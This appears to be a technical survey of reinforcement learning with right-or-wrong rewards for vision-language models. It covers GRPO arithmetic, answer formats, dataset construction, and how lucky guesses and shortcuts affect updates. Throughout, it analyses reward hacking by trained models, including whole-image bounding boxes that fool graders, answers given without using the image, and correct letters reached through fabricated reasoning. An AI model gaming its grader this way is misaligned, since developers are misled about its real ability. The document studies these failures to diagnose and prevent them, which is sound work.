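# Reward hacking and answer shortcuts when vision-language models are trained on right and wrong answers

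## How vision-language models are trained on right and wrong answers

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. People use them to read charts, solve geometry problems from a diagram, or answer questions about the scene around a car. Developers build these models in stages. The model first learns to predict text and to connect text with pictures, then imitates worked examples. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a numerical reward determines which kinds of answer become more likely.

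For that last stage, many developers now use an outcome reward, which is based only on the final answer and is usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs a question and a label (the known right answer), but no human ratings of each response and no second model trained to predict those ratings. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, describes such a stage, covering mathematics, coding, visual puzzles and locating things in images. The team designed every task so that a rule or a program could check the solution.

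An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A model that guesses the right letter or number, picks it up from a cue in the wording, or finds it without using the image gets the same reward as one that looked at the image and reasoned. Most of what is known about how often this happens and what to do about it comes from 2025 and 2026 studies of open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The strongest commercial models are probably much larger, and their makers publish less about training, so a result from a 7-billion-parameter model may not apply to them.

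### One question, five attempts

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on plots of labelled points in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. In one example, the model has to give the x-coordinate of the lowest of eight points. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the correct answer is −1.

At the start of a training step, the model receives the image and the question and writes five responses, with enough randomness that they differ. Each complete response is called a rollout. It contains a reasoning trace (the text the model writes before its final answer) and then the answer. A grader, the program or model that turns a response into a reward, extracts the answer and compares it with the correct answer, −1. In this study, a correct answer earns half a point. A response earns the other half, called the format reward, if it contains exactly one non-empty answer inside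 a pair of answer tags. The format reward exists because a program has to find an answer before it can check it.

Suppose the five responses come out as below. The responses are invented, but the scoring rule is the one Ye and colleagues used.

| Rollout | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds K8, reads its x-coordinate, answers −1 | 1 | +1.07 |
| 2 | Finds K8, reads its y-coordinate by mistake, answers −1 | 1 | +1.07 |
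| 3 | Picks the wrong point, answers 4 | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| 4 | Picks the wrong point, answers 2 | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Answers 3, without the tags | 0 | −1.60 |

The last column is the advantage, the number by which an update raises or lowers the probability of a rollout. It comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics and that most of the vision-language studies have taken over. GRPO scores each rollout against the others sampled for the same question:

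A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. In the example, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative.

The advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group. If all five responses had been wrong and only the fifth had lacked its tags, the other four would each have received an advantage of +0.5, and the update would have made those wrong answers more likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout also gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the sentence that misreads the plot in rollout 2 exactly as much as the correct reading in rollout 1.

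Clipping is the first of two devices that keep the update from going too far. Training software often takes several small steps on one batch of rollouts, so the model being updated drifts away from the model that generated them. Clipping compares each token's new probability with its old one and, past a set ratio, stops giving credit for further change. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and university partners, works through the usual setting of 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets credit for rising only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Tokens that are already likely can therefore rise freely, while rare ones rise slowly. *DAPO* also reports that the sampled responses in some groups became nearly identical as training went on. Its experiments were on text-only mathematics,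 but the clipping rule is the same when the prompt contains an image.

The other device is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. This KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two models' token probabilities diverge. DeepSeekMath gave it a weight of 0.04. The DAPO team removed it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. *Beacon* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, also turns it off. Its other settings are typical of current work: eight rollouts per question, clipping at 0.2, and a frozen vision encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into something the language model can process. Because the encoder is frozen, training can only change how the model uses the visual information it receives.

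Two methods related to GRPO are common. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the average reward of the *other* rollouts from each rollout's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation (*Back to Basics*, 2024). Under RLOO, rollout 1 above would score +0.5 and rollout 5 would score −0.75. DAPO keeps the GRPO advantage but raises the upper clipping limit, drops the drift penalty, weights every token equally instead of every response, and discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong.

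That last change addresses groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability p, Ye and colleagues give the chance that five rollouts include both right and wrong answers as 1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5. This is about 94% at p = 0.5 but under 10% at p = 0.02, so most of the computation spent on a very hard question is wasted.

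Late in training, most or all groups can be wasted because the answers within each one earn the same reward. Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on multiple-choice questions about driving scenes. Their reward was +2 for the right option, −1 for a wrong one and −2 when the grader could extract no option, plus or minus 0.5 for strict format and 0.25 for extractability. The average group reward climbed from the minimum of −2.75 to the maximum of +2.75, and by the end the rewards within every logged group were identical. They describe this as the learning signal starving. Learning can continue after the reward looks saturated, though. In the plot-reading run of Ye and colleagues, the training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on denser plots that the model had not trained on kept rising until about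 step 75.

Format rewards can raise a model's accuracy just by making its answers easier to parse. Rickesh and colleagues checked for this by looking at the 215 test questions that their model got wrong before training and right after. The original wrong answer was readable in 213 cases and unreadable in only two, so the gain of 1.65 percentage points came almost entirely from changed answers. Another team could easily find the opposite with a base model that formats badly, so this check is worth repeating each time. The Qwen3-VL team partly avoids the issue by putting the required format in the prompt and giving no extra reward for following it.

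### When the reward and the goal come apart

The trainer wants a model that can read plots, and uses a match between the model's answer and the reference answer, such as −1 and −1, as a proxy for that ability. Reward hacking, in the broad sense also used in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), means raising the measured reward without a corresponding improvement in the intended task. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and may hide things in the wrong cabinets.

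Other definitions are stricter. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term only for cases where optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring when the optimised model does worse on the true reward than a base policy, the behaviour it is compared against.

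The choice of definition matters for vision-language models. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward, and its accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and supported by the reasoning, as judged by a second model, rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. If the trainer wanted supported answers, this is reward hacking under the broad definition, because accuracy rose 4.6 points while the intended measure rose 0.1. It isn't hacking under a definition that requires a loss, because neither measure fell. The broad definition is more useful for judging a training run, since the likely mistake is to read the 4.6-point gain as better reasoning. But it requires the trainer to state the intended task in advance, because a trainer who wanted only correct answers would count the whole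 gain as progress.

Rule-based checking doesn't favor confident prose or long answers, as a learned reward model may. The DAPO team chose it to avoid reward hacking, and the Qwen3-VL report makes a similar case for it. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that this kind of reward checks only the answer, so guesses and fabricated reasoning can still pass.

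Discussions of this subject tend to conflate four things that call for different remedies. One is the lucky guess, and rollout 2 in the table is at least close to that, since its faulty reasoning happened to reach the labeled answer. A single such event is no evidence of how the model will do on the next plot. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the K8 plot has a twin in which K8 is at (6, −1), and there the same misreading gives −1, which is wrong.

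A learned shortcut, by contrast, is a habit of the model. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. The most relevant kind here is the answer-level shortcut, which produces the rewarded answer without the intended reasoning or perception. For example, if the lowest point were at x = −1 in most plots of a carelessly built collection, a model could learn to answer −1 whenever a question mentioned the lowest point. This would work on most plots from that collection, including the held-out test plots, so an ordinary test score would not reveal the shortcut.

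A faulty grader rewards wrong answers, whereas a lucky guess or a shortcut is rewarded only when it produces the right one. If the grader for the K8 question had accepted any response with −1 anywhere between the tags, a list of all the integers from −10 to 10 would have received full marks. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a real visual case, in which models asked to draw a box around an object inflated their hit rate by drawing boxes that covered the whole image. The remedy is to repair the grader, since new questions would not help much.

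A model can also fail because it lacks the ability to do the task. Rollouts 3 and 4 picked the wrong point, and the reward correctly marked them wrong. Inability gets confused with the other problems because a model that cannot read a plot still has to answer, so it guesses and is sometimes right. It also looks like a shortcut, because a model that never learned to find points may fail the same test as one that learned to skip finding them. The first model may need easier questions or a better vision encoder, while the second needs questions on which skipping that step does not earn reward.

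None of the four requires the model to intend anything. The update multiplies changes in probability by an advantage that depends only on rewards, so a habit that goes along with reward grows. Some of the literature uses stronger language. In their survey, for example, Wang and colleagues write of deception and of models that strategically manipulate the systems that judge them. That language may suit agents that can edit their own tests, but it isn't needed to describe a model that answers −1 too often.

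### What the image adds

Outcome rewards ignore the reasoning in both text-only and image training, but reasoning about images is harder to check. *V-tableR1* (2026) argues that a mathematical proof in text is logically absolute, while tying a reasoning step to a region of pixels is ambiguous and hard to check strictly. Most outcome rewards for mathematics never check the proof, so this contrast better describes what a trainer could check than what trainers usually do check. A text problem gives all its facts in words, so a second program or model can compare the reasoning with them. In an image problem, the decisive facts are in the picture, and a claim such as "K8 is the lowest point" reads the same whether the model read it from the image or made it up.

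One grader in the study by Jia and colleagues was a language model that scored reasoning traces without seeing the images. It was therefore instructed not to count a statement as an error if the statement could plausibly have come from the image and the text did not contradict it. Such a grader can catch a trace that contradicts itself, but it cannot check whether the trace describes the image correctly.

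The driving questions used by Rickesh and colleagues come with views from eight cameras. Their grader checks the chosen option and its format, but not which views support the choice. *ASTERISM* (2026) points out that, on questions with several images, GRPO and DAPO give every token of a response the same advantage, so they treat an answer read off a single image the same as one that combines several. Neither the grader nor the update measures visual grounding, which means basing an answer on what the image shows.

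Training on right and wrong answers can improve a vision-language model even when the training images contain no information. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with every image replaced by a blank grey canvas. When tested with real images, the model still showed about half the improvement that training with the real images had produced. Some developers screen for this problem before reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-VL team, for example, assembled worked examples for its reasoning models to imitate before that stage, and discarded any visual mathematics problem that a text-only model could solve without the picture. For the reinforcement learning questions, the report instead describes filters based on difficulty. The team dropped multimodal questions if all 16 sampled answers were wrong, as well as easy questions that the model in training already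 got right more than 90% of the time. Both filters would keep a question that the model can answer half the time from its wording alone.

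## Why multiple-choice questions are used and what their labels cost

This kind of reinforcement learning needs thousands of questions about images, each with an answer that a program can check. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest source. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, give the usual reasons for using them: a lot of image and video data already has this form, models can be evaluated on it reliably, the labels cost little, and a right-or-wrong reward needs no outside grader. Their paper is mostly about how the format can damage a model's reasoning, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate its advantages.

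Many labelled multiple-choice questions with images already exist. In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) assembled about 16,100 of them from three published collections without writing any new ones. They kept only multiple-choice questions that come with an image, which left all 7,800 questions in M3CoT, a collection on general topics, all 2,100 in Geometry3K, and 6,200 of the 12,700 in ScienceQA.

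Each of those labels is a single letter. Worked examples for a model to imitate take much more work to produce, because they also need written reasoning. In *Video-R1*, Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model write out reasoning for about 260,000 image and video questions, and about 165,000 of the results survived filtering. They could use the full set for reinforcement learning, because that stage needs only the answers.

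Checking a letter is also fast and exact. A correct open answer can take several forms, such as 0.5, 1/2 or "one half", and a program that misses one of them will mark a right answer wrong. The alternative is to train a model to do the marking. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes two such graders for mathematics, built while training a model that takes both text and images. Each grader needed about 800,000 training examples. In spot checks, the simpler one was right 84.4% of the time, and the other, which reasons in writing before giving a verdict, was right 98.5% of the time. Lettered options remove the need for a grading model, and with it the risk that the model in training learns to fool the grader.

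Multiple choice also gives weak models some reward to learn from. A model that can't solve a problem will almost never produce the right number, but it will pick the right letter out of four about a quarter of the time. With eight rollouts per question, about 90% of groups then contain the mixture of right and wrong answers that GRPO needs, compared with about 15% for an open question that the model gets right 2% of the time. Multiple choice therefore produces more updates, but they are useful only if some of the right letters came from reading the image, because a group that is mixed purely by luck carries no information about the task.

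### What each format costs and what a guess earns

The table compares the common formats. The last column gives the average reward for a random answer if full marks earn 1 and there is no format reward.

| Format | What the label contains | How the grader checks it | Reward for a random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One word | Exact match | 0.5 |
| Four options, one correct | One letter | Exact match | 0.25 |
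| Four options, several correct, credit per option | A yes or no for each option | Option by option | 0.5 |
| Four options, several correct, all or nothing | A yes or no for each option | Exact match of the whole set | 0.06 |
| Number | A value, sometimes with a tolerance | Parse and compare | Near 0, but higher for small counts |
| Short phrase | The phrase and accepted synonyms | Text match after clean-up | Near 0 |
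| Bounding box | Four coordinates for each object | Overlap with the labelled box | Near 0 for small objects |
| Free text | A reference answer or marking instructions | Word overlap or a judging model | Depends on the grader |

The two formats that allow several correct options differ only in the marking. One gives credit for each option the model judges correctly, and the other gives credit only if it judges all of them correctly. A model that decides on each of four options by a coin flip averages 0.5 with credit per option, but its chance of getting all four right is (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. Credit per option can reward a lazy answer even more. If only one of the four options is correct, a model that ticks nothing earns 0.75.

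The chance reward of 0.25 for an ordinary four-option question assumes that all four options look equally likely, and often they don't. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes a training question about whether an obstacle blocks a robot from reaching a drawer. The options are "cannot be determined", "no", "yes" and "partially reachable", and the answer is "no". A model that dismisses the first and last options as unlikely has a one-in-two chance without looking at the robot. Labeling a multiple-choice question is easy, but writing good distractors (the wrong options) is harder, and the chance reward depends on them.

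Guessing can also work in open formats. A question about how many people are sitting at a table has only a few likely answers. For bounding boxes, a common measure of overlap divides the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes by the total area they cover. A predicted box around the whole image therefore scores the fraction of the image that the labelled box fills. With a pass mark of 0.5, it passes whenever the labelled box covers at least half the image.

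Open formats mainly require more work on the grader and the labels. Sarch and colleagues needed ten different reward functions to cover their data, including ones for numbers, lists of synonyms, orderings, boxes and mouse clicks. They first had a large language model clean the reference answers. It stripped units and currency signs, turned numbers into decimals, and discarded most questions whose answers had several values or needed a judgement about meaning. For multiple-choice questions, the clean-up only had to reduce each answer to one letter.

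Free text takes the most resources to mark and is the hardest to mark well. Feng and colleagues score it with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and word sequences an answer shares with a reference, so a wrong answer that uses the right vocabulary can get partial credit. Sarch and colleagues instead use a 32-billion-parameter model that gives marks from 1 to 10. To reduce reward hacking, they instruct it to penalise answers that include comments on their own quality, a precaution that isn't needed when the answer is a letter.

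### What the training sets contain

Ease of checking strongly influences which questions these models are trained on. Feng and colleagues chose mostly multiple-choice and numerical questions because simple rules can mark the answers accurately, and added a smaller share of free-text, text-reading and estimation questions. Their set has about 116,000 general video questions, 37,000 on mathematics, 37,000 on knowledge, and smaller groups on charts, spatial reasoning, reading text in images and general images. *AdaTooler-V* (2025), with 300,000 questions, gives the same reason for the same choice in nearly the same words. *VideoRFT* (2025) has 310,000 questions in the same five answer formats.

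In *ReWatch-R1* (2025), 50.2% of the 170,862 questions about 10,989 videos are multiple choice and the rest are open. *Visionary-R1* (2025) combines 11 datasets with about 272,600 questions in total, about 42% of them from datasets labelled as multiple choice. Those datasets cover diagrams, everyday scenes and some of the mathematics, while the chart, table and document datasets mostly have text or numbers as answers. A shortcut that works only on lettered options would therefore apply to more questions in some subjects than in others. The set that Wang, Xu and colleagues assembled is entirely multiple choice.

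Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) introduced another widely used collection, ViRL39K, in *VL-Rethinker*. It has 38,870 questions on mathematics, science, charts and other subjects. The team combined public datasets with material from the web, accepted only questions with an objectively verifiable answer, and rephrased questions for variety. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the same collection for training, describes every question in it as programmatically generated, but the makers' account is more authoritative. The difference matters to anyone reusing the data because questions from the web can carry label errors and wording habits that a program would not introduce.

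Many of these labels contribute little once training starts. When Wang, Qu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model, only about 40% of the questions produced a mixture of right and wrong answers at the start, and fewer than 20% did after 256 steps; the rest gave no learning signal. The team therefore chose questions to suit each model's ability, about 16,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the two larger ones. Only roughly half of the 38,870 labels collected were useful to any one model, and which ones were useful varied by model.

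Borrowing benchmark questions for training can also make training and test data overlap. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) draws its 47,000 training questions from 24 open benchmarks. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) trains on 44,000 questions from ten datasets, including MathVerse. Several of the other studies, including those of Wang, Xu and colleagues and Wang, Qu and colleagues, use MathVerse as a test. A trainer who took training data from one project and tests from another could test a model on questions it had already been trained on, and would have to compare the individual questions to find out.

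Leaving out tasks that are hard to mark can also weaken a model's ability to chat about images. Sarch and colleagues divided their 600,000 questions, from 59 datasets, equally among six kinds of task. One kind was captions and instruction following, where many answers need a judging model. They report that training had to include open-ended tasks like these to preserve the model's chat ability. Their experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the trade-off seems likely to hold more widely, since a reward for matching a letter doesn't measure the quality of longer answers.

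### Questions written by models

When existing exam questions run out, a trainer can have models write new ones. This approach suits medicine, where privacy rules keep many image collections closed and the expert-labelled ones are small. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs*, started with 23,788 sets of figures from open-access biomedical papers, each with a caption and, where available, the passage that discusses the figure.

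A 108-billion-parameter model received the images and the text and wrote a question with five options and a letter for the answer. Its instructions called for a question that requires looking at specific features of the image, exactly one best answer, and strong distractors of the same kind as the right option. The caption makes the labels cheap because it contains facts a specialist has already written down, so the model doesn't have to diagnose the image unaided. The model that later trains on the question doesn't get the caption.

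A verifier model then graded each question using the same images and text. It first ran seven pass-or-fail checks, for example that only one option was correct and that the question didn't copy the answer from the source. It then awarded points for qualities such as plausible distractors and options of similar length, and subtracted points for faults such as medical errors. The final score was the points earned divided by the maximum available, and a question needed at least 0.967 to pass. With four to eight criteria worth one to four points each, missing a single one-point criterion was enough to fail.

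The verifier could grade 23,635 of the questions, and 22,903 of those passed the first checks. Only 13,087 earned the near-perfect final score required, so about 45% of the original figure sets produced nothing usable. Almost all of the loss came from that requirement.

Huang, Wang and colleagues then trained two models on 5,000 of the accepted questions and tested them on six medical benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 49.1% to 55.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 53.5% to 57.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also trained both models on questions from an older recipe, which a model writes from text alone, and accuracy reached 54.3% for the smaller model and 54.4% for the larger. The text-only questions thus produced about three quarters of the smaller model's gain but less than a quarter of the larger model's. Checking the generated questions with the verifier added only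 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger, compared with using them unchecked.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also conclude that more verified data consistently helps, but their results support this only in part. With all 13,087 questions instead of 5,000, the larger model scored slightly higher, at 58.2%, but the smaller one scored slightly lower, at 55.2%.

These gains may not mean that the model learned to read scans. All six benchmarks measure multiple-choice accuracy, which could rise just because the model got better at handling options. The pipeline also never has a model attempt the questions without the image, although the instructions ask for questions that require it. The verifier uses the wording and sources to judge whether each question is sound. Testing the questions without the image would be easy to add and would catch those that look visual but can be answered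 from the text.

### Tasks with no single right answer

Some tasks, such as writing a story or giving advice, have no single correct answer to use as a label. Trainers normally score responses to these tasks with a learned reward model. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead turns them into two-option questions. The paper uses text-only models, but the conversion doesn't depend on that.

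One training method uses existing preference datasets, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and a rejected one. The model sees the two responses in random order and chooses which is better, earning 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. The hope is that a model that learns to recognise good writing will also write better.

A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with this approach averaged 40.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.5 for the same model trained the usual way, with a reward model scoring its responses. The lead was 1.75 points when both methods used the same prompts. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.3 points over its counterpart, but a 14-billion-parameter model without built-in reasoning gained only 0.5. The approach therefore seems to depend on the model already reasoning before it answers.

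When Zhang and colleagues trained on the converted two-option questions alone, the model's responses became much shorter. They therefore brought the reward model back for a small set of ordinary writing prompts (5% of the original collection) and weighted its score at 0.1. Random guessing also earns more reward on average with two options than in any other single-answer format, and the labels in these questions record somebody's preference rather than a fact.

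Image descriptions pose the same difficulty as stories, since many different wordings can be good. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* avoids this by using a labelled question. The model describes the image, and a frozen copy of the model then tries to answer the question from that description alone. The description earns a reward if the copy answers correctly. But the label covers only the final answer, so a description can earn the reward even if everything in it that the question didn't ask about is wrong.

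### How laboratories select questions

Kimi Team and colleagues set the clearest rule against multiple choice. They excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from reinforcement learning because a model can reach the accepted answer through faulty reasoning. They also removed any other question that a model guessed correctly within eight attempts without reasoning.

Almost no multiple-choice question could pass that second test. Eight independent random picks from four options include the right one about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75^8), and eight picks from ten options include it 57% of the time. The test is more informative for open questions, where it identifies answers that are easy to guess, such as small counts.

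Applying the ban to the corpora above would remove all of the data that Wang, Xu and colleagues used, half of the data in *ReWatch-R1* and about 42% of the data in *Visionary-R1*. That would be a large loss for a small team, though some of these questions would still work without the options. The Kimi report first appeared in January 2025, and the company's practice may have changed since. Later that year, the Baidu team did the opposite and converted open tasks into two-option questions. The Qwen3-VL team says it requires solutions that a rule or program can check, which would allow either approach.

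In 2026, Sarch and colleagues, a university group, followed a milder rule. They rejected datasets of yes/no questions to limit guessing but kept questions with more options, including the one about the drawer. Of more than 250 candidate datasets, about 100 passed the automatic checks. They then read about 50 examples from each and kept the 59 datasets that had unambiguous questions, answers their graders could handle, and an error rate below 5%. Fifty examples is a small sample for estimating an error rate that low. A dataset with two errors in 50 would pass, but its true error rate could still be above 10%.

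Training on the whole datasets selected this way raised the average score on science and mathematics benchmarks by 4.6 points, while training on a random sample from all the candidates lowered it by 0.2. Removing individual questions had less consistent effects. Sarch and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter model to screen out questions that were vague, unrelated to the image or impossible to verify. After this screening, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.9 points higher on spatial tasks but 1.8 points lower on science and mathematics. They kept the screening for every kind of task it applied to because they judged that the largest gains outweighed the losses.

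## How a policy update treats a correct guess

What a lucky answer does to a model depends on the update, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Take a reward of 1 or 0 with no format reward, and let p be the fraction of a question's rollouts that are correct. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). GRPO's advantages therefore take only two values, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves:

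correct rollout: +√((1 − p)/p)

wrong rollout: −√(p/(1 − p))

With two correct rollouts out of eight, the fraction correct, p, is 0.25, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. As in the K8 example, rollouts with sound and faulty reasoning get the same advantage if both end in the right answer.

Rarer successes get larger advantages. A single correct rollout in a group of eight gets +2.65, and one in a group of 16 gets +3.87. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO as a weighted contrast between right and wrong samples, with weights that depend on how often the model succeeds. This suits hard open-ended questions, where a rare success probably reflects good reasoning, but on a multiple-choice question a rare success may reflect only luck.

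### How many correct answers rest on failed reasoning

Suppose a model reaches the answer by sound reasoning on 40% of attempts and guesses at random among four options on the rest. The guesses are right on 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% of all attempts, so 55% of the answers are correct, and 27% of those (0.15/0.55) are lucky guesses. If sound reasoning succeeds on only 10% of attempts, lucky guesses make up 69% of the correct answers (0.225/0.325).

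Wang, Xu and colleagues, whose all-multiple-choice training set came up earlier, give the general formula:

P(failed reasoning | correct answer) = P(correct, failed) / [P(correct, failed) + P(correct, sound)]

They also assume that each question has exactly one correct line of reasoning, because most problems have a unique solution. But a problem with one answer can have several valid methods, such as similar triangles or coordinates in geometry. The formula still works if "sound" covers every valid method, but the assumption can distort measurements of how often reasoning is faulty. Wang, Xu and colleagues checked 100 correct answers per benchmark by hand, comparing a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning with published solutions. On average, 25% of the correct answers had faulty reasoning, with rates from 11% on ScienceQA to 64% on MathVision. These figures could be somewhat high, because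 a checker who expects the published method may mark a valid alternative as faulty.

The paper also assumes that sound reasoning always leads to the right option, but its test of this is weak. The test took responses with correct reasoning, deleted the final letter and had the model finish each one four times. The four completions nearly always chose the same option. But the responses already stated the conclusion before the deleted letter, so the test mainly shows that the model can copy it.

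Even so, the figures are consistent with a model that guesses when its reasoning fails. The model's accuracy on MathVision was 24.1%, so sound reasoning accounts for about 8.7 points and faulty reasoning for 15.4. Faulty reasoning therefore led to the right option about 17% of the time. The same calculation gives 18% to 24% for the other five benchmarks, close to the accuracy of random guessing among four to six options.

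Weak distractors make a question easier to guess. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) splits success after failed reasoning into a random part, which is 1/n for n options, and a part that comes from weak distractors. If the model can rule out two of the four options without solving the problem, the share of correct answers that are guesses rises from 27% in the first example to 0.30/0.70, or 43%.

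### Whether lucky guesses teach bad reasoning

Two papers argue that training on lucky guesses teaches bad reasoning, but they consider the rollouts that guessed correctly and leave out similar ones that guessed wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the large advantages for rare correct guesses push the model towards guessing. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn unreliable reasoning when it earns full reward.

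If the model can't read the diagram, makes up its reasoning and picks a letter at random, two rollouts in a group of eight might be right. Each piece of made-up reasoning then had a one-in-four chance of an advantage of +1.73 and a three-in-four chance of −0.58, for an average of 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58 ≈ 0. The average is zero for any number of correct guesses, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and each rollout was equally likely to be correct. In a group of 16 with one correct guess, that rollout gets +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each, though their reasoning is no worse. When correctness is independent of the reasoning text, the expected effect of the update on that text is zero, and the update only adds noise.

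Every correct rollout for a given multiple-choice question ends in the same letter, say C, and no wrong one does. The update therefore makes C more likely for that question whatever the reasoning was, and with enough repetition the model will always answer C. The training reward rises, but the model has learned only the answer to that question. It has little chance to memorise answers this way if the run covers each question once or twice, and more if the run keeps repeating a small set.

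*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, shows that an idealised policy update makes correct answers more likely when reward and correctness are positively correlated. The same algebra applies to any feature of a response. For example, a habit of reasoning becomes more common if rollouts with that habit earn more than the group's average reward, and less common if they earn less.

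Failed reasoning usually earns less. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derive the average advantages for large groups. Let c be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards:

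sound reasoning: +(1 − c)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

With c = 0.40, α = 1 and β = 0.25, sound reasoning gets +0.90 on average and flawed reasoning gets −0.60. With c = 0.10, they get +1.44 and −0.16. In this second case, 69% of the correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, but the update still weakly discourages flawed reasoning on balance.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same condition for graders that make random mistakes. The outcome depends on how often the grader rewards good responses minus how often it rewards bad ones. If the difference is positive, mistakes slow learning without changing where it ends up, but if it is negative, the model gets worse. In the paper's GRPO runs, a 3-billion-parameter text model trained on Python problems switched from improving to declining where the theory predicts. A four-option answer check can be seen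 as a noisy grader of reasoning. In the example, it rewards all of the sound reasoning and a quarter of the flawed reasoning, so the difference is 0.75.

### Evidence that complicates this account

Even when the expected push is zero, a single update can do damage because it relies on a small sample. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) measures this noise by cutting correct rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter text models at 90% of their reasoning and having the models finish them again. Short rollouts often ended in a wrong answer the second time, so the original reward had gone to reasoning that hadn't determined the answer. A substantial fraction of the incorrect rollouts had been on the right track, and training would have penalised their good steps.

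Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied rewards set by coin flips, for which the average advantage is exactly zero. They found that clipping itself makes the model's output less varied, though it adds no meaningful learning signal. Several models nevertheless got better at mathematics under such rewards, and researchers disagree about why. Training on questions whose answers a model can only guess may therefore change it, for instance by making it more certain of whatever it already tended to say.

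The results of Ding and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained a 7-billion-parameter text model on mathematics and used a larger model to check the reasoning behind correct answers. About 30% of the correct rollouts had flawed reasoning, and this share barely changed as accuracy rose. In the guessing example, it falls from 69% to 27% as the share of all rollouts with sound reasoning rises from 10% to 40%. The likely explanation is that most of the flawed rollouts weren't guesses, since a random number is rarely the right answer to such problems. If a rollout that skips a step is right about as often as a careful one, α and β are nearly equal and the update hardly favors either kind of rollout.

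Ding and colleagues also tried giving rollouts with correct answers but flawed reasoning the same reward as rollouts with wrong answers. Progress was slower at first, but accuracy on competition problems ended higher. This could have happened even if the ordinary reward wasn't teaching flawed reasoning, but only doing too little to discourage it. In the example with 10% sound reasoning, the change would take the average advantage of flawed reasoning from −0.16 to −0.33 and that of sound reasoning from +1.44 to +3.

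Something similar may explain a result in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026). On questions that a text model rarely solved at the start of training, correct answers came with worse reasoning, as rated by another model, and the reasoning stayed poor throughout. The paper interprets this as shortcut use that amounts to unintentional reward hacking, but an average push near zero would also leave the reasoning as poor as it started.

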